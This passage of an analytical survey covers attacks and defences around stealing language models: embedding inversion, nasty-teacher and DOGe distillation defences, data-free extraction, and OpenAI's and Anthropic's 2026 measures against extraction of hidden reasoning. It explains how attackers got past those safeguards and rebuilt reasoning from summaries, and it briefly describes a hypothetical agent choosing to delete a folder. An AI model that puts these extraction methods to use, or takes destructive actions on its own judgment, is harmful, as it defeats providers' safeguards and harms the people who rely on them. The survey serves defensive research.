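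On noisy embeddings, DAEI scored about 154% higher than Vec2Text on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences. The noise had nearly disabled Vec2Text, so DAEI could score this much higher and still be hindered by the noise. But the gain shows that a test with unmodified Vec2Text overstates how much protection the noise gives.

Newer defences try to add more noise to the parts of an embedding that reveal sensitive information. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, let a user choose what to protect, such as names or illnesses. They train a classifier to distinguish sentences that contain these words from the same sentences without them, then add more noise to the dimensions the classifier relies on more heavily. In tests with three attacks, including Vec2Text, this method leaked less than two that spread noise evenly,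 and its embeddings were more useful.

The method has a formal guarantee, but its strength depends on the weights. For any two texts, the probability of releasing a given embedding differs by at most a factor of e^(ε·D), where

D = √( Σᵢ vᵢ² / (mᵢ + 0.000001) )

and vᵢ is the difference between the two clean embeddings in dimension i. If a weight is zero, a difference in that dimension counts 1,000 times as much as it would with a weight of 1, so the guarantee there is almost worthless. The weights come from one classifier, which may overlook a dimension that another attacker could use.

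Other defences depend on keeping part of the method secret. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes a network that learns protective alterations using a classifier of personal information, and assumes the attacker has neither the network nor the classifier. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions multiplying all embeddings by a secret number. This leaves each vector's direction unchanged, so an attacker who knows the vectors' usual length can rescale them.

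A defence tested only against Vec2Text may also fail against attackers that work differently. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers a text's main meaning without training a separate model for each embedding service. *ALGEN* (2025) describes translating stolen embeddings into the attacker's own embedding space, where a text generator is already available.

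### Teachers that mislead their students

Defences against distillation try to spoil what a student model learns while keeping the teacher's answers right. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", an image classifier trained to minimise

task loss − λ · KL(teacher, second network)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the top label correct, while the second pushes the remaining scores away from those of the other network. The effect is similar to a provider distorting the scores in each answer, except that training builds the distortion into the weights.

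*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presented two methods that increased what a student model learned from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. As with other defences that distort scores, an attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the top labels.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its "undistillable" versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than the originals, or within one percentage point of them, on every reported measure. The student models used to test them came from the same two model families as the smaller models used in training, so the tests provide little evidence about other kinds of students.

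### MeCo and copying without data

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no relevant images and trains a generator to produce useful queries. To improve the generator, the attacker alters a query slightly and compares the two responses. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MeCo, a defence that disrupts this comparison.

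MeCo doesn't simulate an attacker, but uses a small network to add random, input-dependent alterations to every query before the classifier sees it. The developer trains this network and the classifier together to stay accurate on difficult variations of the training data and to keep the scores close to what they would be without the alterations. Nothing keeps the scores stable on inputs far from the training data, where an attacker's invented images usually lie.

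On CIFAR-10, MeCo reduced the classifier's own accuracy from 94.9% to 94.2%. Its effect on copies depended on the attack:

| Attack | Responses used | Copy's accuracy without MeCo | Copy's accuracy with MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Scores | 87.4% | 51.7% |
| DFME, labels only | Labels | Not reported | 41.2% |
| DFME, with the attacker's own random alterations | Scores | 87.4% | 25.8% |
| DFMS-HL | Labels | 84.7% | 76.9% |

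The attack in the third row was meant to be adaptive, but it did worse than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show how well MeCo would work against a capable attacker. DFMS-HL, which was designed for labels, produced a much better copy with 8 million queries than DFME did with 20 million. The best copy made with MeCo in place was about 10 points worse than the best made without it, so a provider should expect a reduction of that size rather than the 36 points in the first row.

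An attacker could also average out the random alterations by repeating each query. MeCo protects less when the attacker's images resemble the training data, because the alterations are small for such images.

Wang et al. (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, trained a classifier to resist the attack by making changes to its weights matter more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, improved the attack by making the attacker's generator more stable, and produced better copies than the leading earlier method on four image collections.

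### DOGe and the last layer of a language model

Altering scores or labels does little to protect a chatbot, because student models usually learn from its text. In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only a language model's last linear layer to make its written reasoning harder to learn from while keeping its answers correct. Antidistillation sampling has the same aim but intervenes as the model samples each token, so unlike DOGe it needs extra computation when the model is in use.

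The training minimises the usual loss on correct text. On reasoning tokens only, it also rewards the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a smaller "proxy student". The proxy never changes, so the training simulates a student that does not adapt to the defence.

Li and colleagues defended two teachers with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 100 training steps on school mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

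| Test | Defended teacher | Llama student (1 billion) | Gemma student (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| Science questions (ARC) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

Neither student belonged to the proxy's model family, so the effect carried over to students that the defence had not trained against. The students' losses are harder to interpret, because the paper describes the baseline both as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and as a student before any distillation. If the baseline is the student before distillation, the defended text made the students worse than they were at the start. An attacker would notice this in a simple test and could discard the text.

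The defence is sensitive to the value of λ. At a third of the default value the protection was modest, and at about three times the default the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero. The defence also makes responses worse for honest users in ways that the teacher's accuracy doesn't measure. The defended reasoning contains more expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and in rare cases it becomes meaningless and mixes languages.

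An attacker could train only on the final answers, which DOGe leaves unchanged, or have another model rewrite the reasoning clearly and keep the versions that reach the right answer. Li and colleagues suggest that DOGe could also protect models whose weights are public. But DOGe changes only the last layer, which someone with the weights could retrain.

### Removed, or only harder to read?

The min-max objective is meant to protect against the best possible attacker, but the model is trained against only one attacker, which is still learning. A later attacker can succeed by training for longer against a fixed model, as in the tweet experiments, or by using a signal that the first attacker ignored, as with the shopping records.

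To prove that a secret is gone, a developer would have to show that the outputs have the same distribution whatever the secret is. A failed attack cannot prove this, but some tests are much more convincing than others. Elazar and Goldberg recommend training a new attacker on the finished model and testing it on new data. The evidence is stronger if different kinds of attacker do no better than chance, even with more data and larger networks, but succeed on an undefended model. The defended model should also leak less than an equally accurate model with a simpler defence, such as early stopping.

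The size of the test limits how small a leak it can detect. With 10,000 examples, chance alone moves an attacker's measured accuracy by about half a percentage point, so a true accuracy of 51% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A leak that small may still matter if it is concentrated in a few people's records.

Differential privacy can provably limit membership inference. If a record is equally likely to be in the training set or outside it, a guarantee with parameter ε means that no attacker can be right more often than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 52.5% for ε = 0.1. But Song and Mittal point out that values of ε small enough to give a useful guarantee considerably reduce the model's accuracy.

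No equivalent proof exists for defences against distillation, because a teacher's correct answers are themselves useful training data. The developer can only show that students trained by the best known methods, including ones that discard or rewrite the teacher's reasoning, learn no more from the teacher than they would from freely available text.

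## How well do providers keep a model's hidden reasoning out of its responses?

A model can read the hidden reasoning it has just written and could repeat it to a user, so this text is easier to leak than the model's weights, which it can't recite. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that attackers were obtaining far less of this text than before. Each company measured its own defences, and because each reported the combined effect of several, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training the model.

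### Why providers withhold it

A student model learns more from hidden reasoning than from an answer alone, partly because the reasoning includes approaches that the original model tried and abandoned. The Frontier Model Forum calls hidden reasoning a prime target for adversarial distillation. In both companies' experiments, students generally learned more from full reasoning than from summaries.

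Providers have a commercial reason to protect hidden reasoning, since a competitor that distils a model saves much of the time and money needed to develop one. They also cite safety. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's defences, explains that the ability to find software vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. A student model can learn that ability from a teacher model without also learning to refuse dangerous requests as the teacher does.

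A model's reasoning is often needed again after it answers. For example, an agent that repairs a program over dozens of steps works better if it can refer to its earlier reasoning. Providers therefore return the reasoning in encrypted form instead of deleting it. The customer's software stores it without being able to read it, and sends it back with the next request. An attacker may try to obtain the reasoning behind the current answer or from an earlier request.

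### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Much of the traffic targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek also tried to get Claude to write out reasoning, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

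The attackers adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers of access to Claude ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

A campaign against OpenAI in July specifically targeted hidden reasoning. OpenAI says the operators manipulated interactions with its models and did not break its encryption or reach stored conversations. 日本時事新聞 reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. This figure counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It averages about four requests per user, so an ordinary cap on each account would not have stopped them. OpenAI concluded that people linked to Moonshot were at the centre of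 the campaign.

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of obtaining billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024. Outsiders can't easily check these attributions. Anthropic says it bases its own attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

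### Training on adversarial prompts

The first defence is to train the model not to disclose its reasoning. This usually works as a loop:

1. Developers collect extraction attempts from real traffic and from testers, or have another model generate them.
2. They run the attempts against the model and score the responses.
3. They fine-tune the model to give a safe answer where it previously disclosed reasoning.
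4. They attack the new version, add whatever still works to the collection, and repeat.

Leaks can be hard to score, even though the developer, unlike the attacker, can compare each response with the real reasoning. A close paraphrase should count as a leak even if it shares few words with the original, but an explanation that the model made up afterwards should not, however convincing it is.

With θ again standing for the model's weights and L for the loss, the fine-tuning step can be written as

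minimise over θ [ average L(θ, attack, safe answer) + λ · average L(θ, ordinary request, helpful answer) ]

The second term is necessary because many honest questions resemble attacks. If a student asks a chatbot how it solved an equation, a model trained only on the first term might learn to refuse. Raising λ protects honest users better but may let more attacks succeed.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses attacks that succeeded in the past to train its models to recognise and decline questions that try to draw out their reasoning. It also trains them to keep answering ordinary requests for explanations.

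The fourth step matters most for judging the result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed before fine-tuning and only 4 of the same 1,000 succeed afterwards, a 98% reduction on those attempts. If an attacker who studies the new version writes 1,000 fresh attempts and 90 succeed, the reduction against that attacker is 55%. Another round of training may block those 90 and still leave a method that nobody has tried.

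Fine-tuning can't guarantee that no prompt will draw out the reasoning, so providers add restrictions that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

### Filters on requests and responses

OpenAI uses one classifier to look for extraction attempts in user inputs and another to look for reasoning in the model's outputs. The second also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, such as a search query or a line of code. A customer's software usually receives these values and runs the tools, so reasoning could leak through them even if the visible answer contained none.

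Anthropic's classifier against extraction works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* had earlier described such a design for blocking harmful answers. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange. The second is more accurate but uses more compute, and it examines only the exchanges the first has flagged. If the first stage flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms one in 100 of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests, and the second stage runs on about one request in 20.

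### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, describes two checks that the company's interface makes when a customer sends reasoning back.

The first is whether the current model is allowed to read the reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5, for example, but Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. This prevents an attacker from using an older model with weaker protection to reveal what a newer one wrote. If the model isn't allowed to read the reasoning, the interface leaves it out of the request.

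The second check is whether anything before the reasoning has changed, including the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and all earlier messages. Suppose reasoning is attached to the fourth, sixth and eighth messages of a conversation. If the customer's software edits the fifth message, the reasoning at the sixth and eighth becomes invalid, but the reasoning at the fourth remains valid. The developer chooses whether the interface rejects the whole request or drops the invalid reasoning.

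OpenAI introduced similar rules with GPT-6.2. When someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface discards the reasoning that followed it, and older model families can't read the newer models' reasoning.

These checks have an advantage over training because they don't depend on the attacker's wording. If the interface discards the reasoning, the model never receives it and can't repeat it. But the checks protect only the routes that the provider has thought to cover. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that after OpenAI tightened its interface in August, the security firm Xint still recovered raw reasoning through a feature the changes had missed, and that OpenAI closed the gap on 23 October.

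### Limits on accounts

Both companies also look for groups of accounts that act together. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares warning signs with other providers. Since 20 November, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models. The number of closures indicates how much effort goes into enforcement, but it is weak evidence of how well enforcement works, because it could rise if detection improves or if attackers open more accounts.

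Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, it also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so attackers who send thousands of failed requests have to pay for them.

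### OpenAI's test

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal test in which six AI models acted as attackers. The models had only the information available to an outside user, and they adapted their methods based on the target's responses. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
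|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first rate fell by a factor of 270, from 54% to 0.2%, and the second by a factor of about 25. For an attacker who ran 16,000 attacks, the first drop would mean about 32 successes instead of about 8,640. Even if the test considerably overstates how well the defences work, the kinds of attack it covers now succeed much less often.

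This test is better than many of those used for the defences that distort scores, because the attackers could adapt. But it was OpenAI's own test, with attackers it chose. If they mostly used methods similar to the past attacks in the training data, the low rates would partly reflect that training.

The two columns also differ in too many ways to show what caused the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model with new training, filters and interface rules. For the current request, the rate of successful attacks fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Training could have reduced it to 10% and filters could have stopped 91% of the remaining attacks, or training could have had no effect and filters could have stopped 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

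Reasoning from earlier requests was originally easier to extract than the reasoning behind the current answer, but it is now harder. This would be expected if the new interface rules caused much of the improvement, since they apply to reasoning that customers send back and can't protect the reasoning behind the current answer in the same way. OpenAI could test this by switching off one defence at a time. It has also begun applying some of the improved safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the attacks on that model would help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the newer model.

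The average success rate can also be low even when one attacker is effective, and a real attacker would copy that attacker's method. If all six attackers made the same number of attempts, a 0.9% average could mean that five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time.

New methods are a bigger problem, because one that gets past every layer may work nearly every time until the provider notices it. Xint's method worked nearly every time at every level of reasoning effort it tried. Xint tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't show a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. But a new method could work just as well against Astra, and an average measured beforehand wouldn't reflect it. OpenAI advises other developers to keep records of successful attacks and rerun them whenever they update their defences. This catches old weaknesses that reappear, but developers need new attackers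 to find new ones.

### Anthropic's measurement

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic reports that distillers are extracting around 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from its live service than before, but it calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

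If distillers had been taking a billion tokens a month, they would now be taking anywhere from 10 million to 100 million.

This figure has an advantage over OpenAI's because it reflects real attackers with money and a strong motive. But Anthropic can only count extraction it recognises. If some distillers found a method its classifiers miss, the measured amount would fall while the true amount stayed the same. The measured amount would also fall if distillers moved to another provider. Anthropic warns that they can switch to less protected models, and gives this as a reason for other companies to adopt similar defences.

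Like OpenAI, Anthropic used several measures at once, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from training. Between late August and late September, it introduced the conversation check for new accounts and resumed charging for blocked requests, while also closing accounts. According to 许, the classifiers have blocked several new kinds of attack, which is some evidence that they do more than recognise old ones.

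### Blocked requests

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That rate is negligible for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but an agent may send 200 requests in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, about 18% of such tasks would have at least one request wrongly blocked.

The share of blocked requests that come from honest users also depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the classifier catches every attack, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of all blocked requests come from honest users. Honest users who study how models reason, or who ask for unusually detailed explanations, are probably blocked more often than others because their requests are more likely to resemble attacks.

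Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that these users may have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic acknowledges this but says it charges only where false positives are below the 0.1% limit. That limit relies on Anthropic's own judgement of which requests were legitimate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay on another set of Anthropic's restrictions, argues that the company's classifiers have historically blocked too much.

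OpenAI's November document doesn't give the rate of wrongly blocked requests, as 日本時事新聞 notes. The 0.2% figure is hard to judge without it, because a filter can stop nearly every attack if it also blocks enough legitimate requests.

Anthropic also loses revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers. It says the loss is meaningful, on traffic of trillions of tokens, and that providers have a financial incentive to do nothing about distillation.

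### Software that has to change

Many programs edit a conversation as it goes along. They shorten old tool results to save money, replace early messages with a summary, or update the date in the instructions. Under the new rules, any of these changes can invalidate the model's later reasoning. OpenAI's newer models then have to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer.

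Anthropic's check is on by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. This spares existing customers a sudden failure. But a developer with an older account may test a program and see no errors, while the interface rejects requests from people who run the same program with newer accounts. Anthropic offers a setting that reports which reasoning would fail the check without changing how the request behaves.

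Both companies recommend adding new messages at the end and never altering earlier ones. Anthropic says that developers who already do this, or who use its tools such as Claude Code, don't need to change anything. OpenAI provides a function for shortening long conversations that keeps later reasoning valid.

Switching between models also becomes less useful. Some programs send difficult steps to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheaper one, but when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, the older model continues without Fable's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't charge for the omitted reasoning, and it becomes available again if the conversation returns to Fable.

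Moving a session to another company's model is harder still. In Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), a group of tool developers proposed testing whether customers own their sessions by checking whether they can export the record, cancel their account and have another provider's model continue the work. Encrypted reasoning fails this test because only the original provider can decrypt it. Earendil objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and receive "useless summaries at best". It also objects to providers withholding some search results and messages between agents.

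### Less sight of what an agent is doing

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers need the reasoning to supervise agents. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, though it is not always a reliable account of what the agent is doing. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might write in its reasoning that it will delete a folder to free up space. Someone who can read this has a chance to intervene before the deletion, which they would not have if they saw only the agent's actions.

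OpenAI already withheld raw reasoning before it introduced the November safeguards, so the safeguards did not remove anything customers were officially allowed to see. O'Shei's criticism applies to the policy of hiding reasoning itself. But the better the safeguards work, the more customers depend on what the provider chooses to show them.

OpenAI argues that even reasoning from permitted work can be dangerous in large quantities, because a student model can learn skills from it that apply well beyond the original tasks. This is a good reason not to give everyone unlimited access. It is a weaker reason to withhold full reasoning from a verified customer who needs it to supervise one agent, although the provider would have to trust that customer not to pass it on. For now, OpenAI offers summaries, which may be enough to reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, but the customer can't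 check whether they leave out anything important.

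## What can still be learned from the summaries and answers that are shown?

A provider that hides a model's reasoning still shows its answers and usually a summary of the reasoning, and a student model can learn a good deal from both. OpenAI found that a student trained on full reasoning generally kept an advantage over one trained on summaries, even after further training. In an academic study of smaller models, that advantage disappeared when the attacker first rebuilt fuller reasoning from the summaries. Other researchers have tried altering the reasoning to mislead students, but the best-known method failed once the students were trained further.

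### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI had a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries a user would see and another on the full reasoning. It then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems with checkable answers and makes its successful approaches more likely.

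The table shows the scores that 日本時事新聞 reports for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar software, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
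| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points and narrowed it on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. The average gap hardly changed, so hiding the reasoning deprived the attacker of something that light further training could not replace.

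But reinforcement learning mattered more than access to the full reasoning. On both tests, the student that had summaries and reinforcement learning beat the one that had full reasoning without reinforcement learning. Its final scores were 73% and 80% as high as those of the student that had full reasoning and reinforcement learning. Some of its performance came from reinforcement learning alone or from what it already knew. Without a score for a student that skipped distillation, it is hard to say how much the student learned from the summaries.

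The result also depended on how much the students could write before answering. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the one trained on full reasoning. Summaries are short, so a student that imitates them may learn to reason briefly, which would help when space is limited but hurt when it is plentiful.

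### Rebuilding the reasoning from a summary

An attacker can expand summaries into longer text before training a student model on them. Suppose a summary reads "added the areas of the two rectangles, subtracted the overlap and got 34". Given the original question, even a weak model can fill in the steps: 4 × 6 = 24, 3 × 5 = 15, and 24 + 15 − 5 = 34.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on mathematics. They began with open models, whose full reasoning they could use for comparison:

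- The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters that had been through reinforcement learning.
- A 7-billion-parameter model summarised the teacher's reasoning. Its summaries described every step and gave the key results, but left out the full derivations.
- A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which had no such training in reasoning, expanded the summaries.
- The student was another Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

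Right after distillation, the student trained on rebuilt reasoning scored lower than the one trained on the teacher's real reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on Minerva Math and MATH500, two collections of difficult problems. Both did better than a student that had reinforcement learning but no distillation.

Javaheri and colleagues left GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, out of this comparison because, they argue, attackers care most about problems their own models can't yet solve. But students trained on rebuilt reasoning sometimes lost more of their ability on GSM8K, so the rebuilt text was not equally good in every respect.

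The team then used summaries from three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also had the full reasoning, which they obtained through a weakness that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt reasoning again performed about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. Google had already closed the weakness in Gemini, so the team could not make this comparison for that model.

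Claude's summaries were the most concise of the three and GPT-5 mini's the most detailed. The attack worked with both, so making summaries as short as Claude's would probably not stop it.

### Why further training can close the gap

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct solution that the student sometimes finds. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each round of training allows eight attempts. It will find a solution in about one round out of 1,250. If distillation raises its success rate to 1 in 50, about 15% of rounds will contain a solution that training can build on. Distilling better reasoning might raise the rate to 1 in 25, so that about 28% of rounds contain one. The student trained on better reasoning will improve sooner, but both may end up solving the problem reliably.

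Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a large k, pass@k shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all, which some researchers call its reasoning boundary. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points out that earlier studies disagreed about whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better, and that this disagreement obscured why leading models' reasoning is valuable.

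Javaheri and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same questions. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy for every model they tried except a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Distillation raised pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, although the team had the resources to test this combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

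The difference comes partly from what each method rewards. In distillation, the student's loss on a teacher's text is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the question, *T* is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t*. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore learns to allow for everything the teacher might write, including approaches it can't yet carry out correctly. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on approaches that lead to right answers.

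Real attackers probably combine the two as well. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. It also reported that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for such training.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is that OpenAI trained its student on the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded them first. A student can't learn to write out a long solution from examples that skip most of it. This would fit how OpenAI's results changed with the reasoning budget. An attacker could easily expand the summaries too, so OpenAI's comparison may overstate how much protection they give.

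The students' size could also matter, because a model with 3 billion parameters might be too small to use everything in the full reasoning, and worse training data would then work just as well. Distillation still improved on reinforcement learning alone, so the training text did make a difference for these students. But rebuilt reasoning that is good enough for a small model could still limit what a large one learns.

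Mathematical reasoning may be unusually easy to reconstruct, because once a summary gives the intermediate results, the missing work is often routine algebra. A model looking for a software vulnerability may read thousands of lines of code, test several explanations and abandon most of them. A summary leaves out much more of that work, and a weak model probably couldn't supply the missing parts. Javaheri and colleagues tested their attack only on mathematics, but they expect it to work on agents too, because agents show many intermediate results.

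OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. The scores are inconclusive because the gap narrowed on one test and widened on the other. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other student models and training procedures. The most useful addition would be a student trained on rebuilt reasoning and then given much more reinforcement learning.

The two results are compatible unless that experiment shows otherwise. Summaries gave little lasting protection when small student models were trained on mathematics, but they may give more when large ones are trained on long cybersecurity tasks, the cases that worry providers most.

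### Useful reasoning that is not the model's own

Reasoning that an attacker's model reconstructs from a summary can help train a student model even if it differs from what the original model wrote. Suppose the original model works out 15 × 14 as 150 + 60, but the summary shows only that it multiplied the numbers and got 210. The attacker's model might reconstruct this as 14 × 14 + 14 = 210. The student would still learn a valid method, but the reconstruction would mislead anyone trying to find out how the original model multiplies.

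The same problem arises when an attacker asks a model to explain itself. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. These explanations could be good training data even if they had little to do with Claude's actual reasoning.

A student model trained on rebuilt reasoning can gain accuracy (correct answers) without fidelity (agreement with the original model's answers), in the terms used for copied classifiers. So summaries can still protect a model's internals even when they fail to protect its abilities. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries also keep responses free of passwords and access keys that a model has memorised and might repeat in its reasoning.

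The low success rates that OpenAI reported for attempts to extract hidden reasoning therefore don't measure this kind of copying, because an attacker could fail to extract any hidden reasoning and still train a better student model from the summaries.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some providers and researchers want users to see the full reasoning. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that tries to make this safer by changing how the teacher, the model being copied, samples its tokens. Among tokens that are likely under the teacher, the method is meant to favour those that harm a student model trained on them.

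Like DOGe, which retrains a teacher's last layer, the method uses a proxy student in place of the attacker's. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on some task, such as solving mathematics problems. One training step on a token *v* moves the proxy's weights in the direction ∇ log p(v; θ), which makes *v* more likely. The effect of that step on the proxy's loss is proportional to

Δ(v) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log p(v; θ)

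If Δ(v) is positive, learning to write *v* makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then samples from adjusted logits:

adjusted logit of v = log p_teacher(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v)

Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the poisoning, as researchers call it.

Calculating Δ(v) directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of the text. The method avoids this because Δ(v) is also the rate at which log p(v; θ) changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that raises its loss. The defender can calculate that direction once, make a slightly worse copy of the proxy, and compare the two:

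Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log p(v; θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. Running both versions of the proxy gives this value for the whole vocabulary at once. In effect, the teacher favours words that the worse proxy likes more than the better one does.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next words, "so", "wait" and "then", whose Δ values are −1, 1 and 0. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.38 and 0.10. With λ = 0.5, they become 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, which makes "wait" the most likely word instead of "so". Over hundreds of tokens, such changes can damage the teacher's reasoning as well as the student's.

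### What happened after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a student a third of that size. The three strengths reduced the teacher's performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 70 problems out of 100 would solve about 63, 49 or 10.

Right after distillation, the defence seemed to work, because the poisoned students scored lower than a student trained on ordinary text. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the 10% and 30% levels performed almost as well as the unpoisoned one. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the poisoned text still helped them.

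At the 86% level, the damage to the student lasted, but the teacher was so bad that a student had little to learn from it and no customer would pay for its answers. A provider could protect its model equally well by selling access to a much worse one. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

The experiment shows that a student's score immediately after distillation can be a poor guide to how well the attacker's final model will perform. It doesn't prove that every form of poisoning will wear off, because the models were tiny compared with commercial ones and the team tested only one combination of teacher and student. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study of these defences that went on to train the student with reinforcement learning. The studies they list include *DOGe* and *The Distillation Game*, a 2026 study of adaptive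 attacks by Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues.

### Keeping the altered text readable

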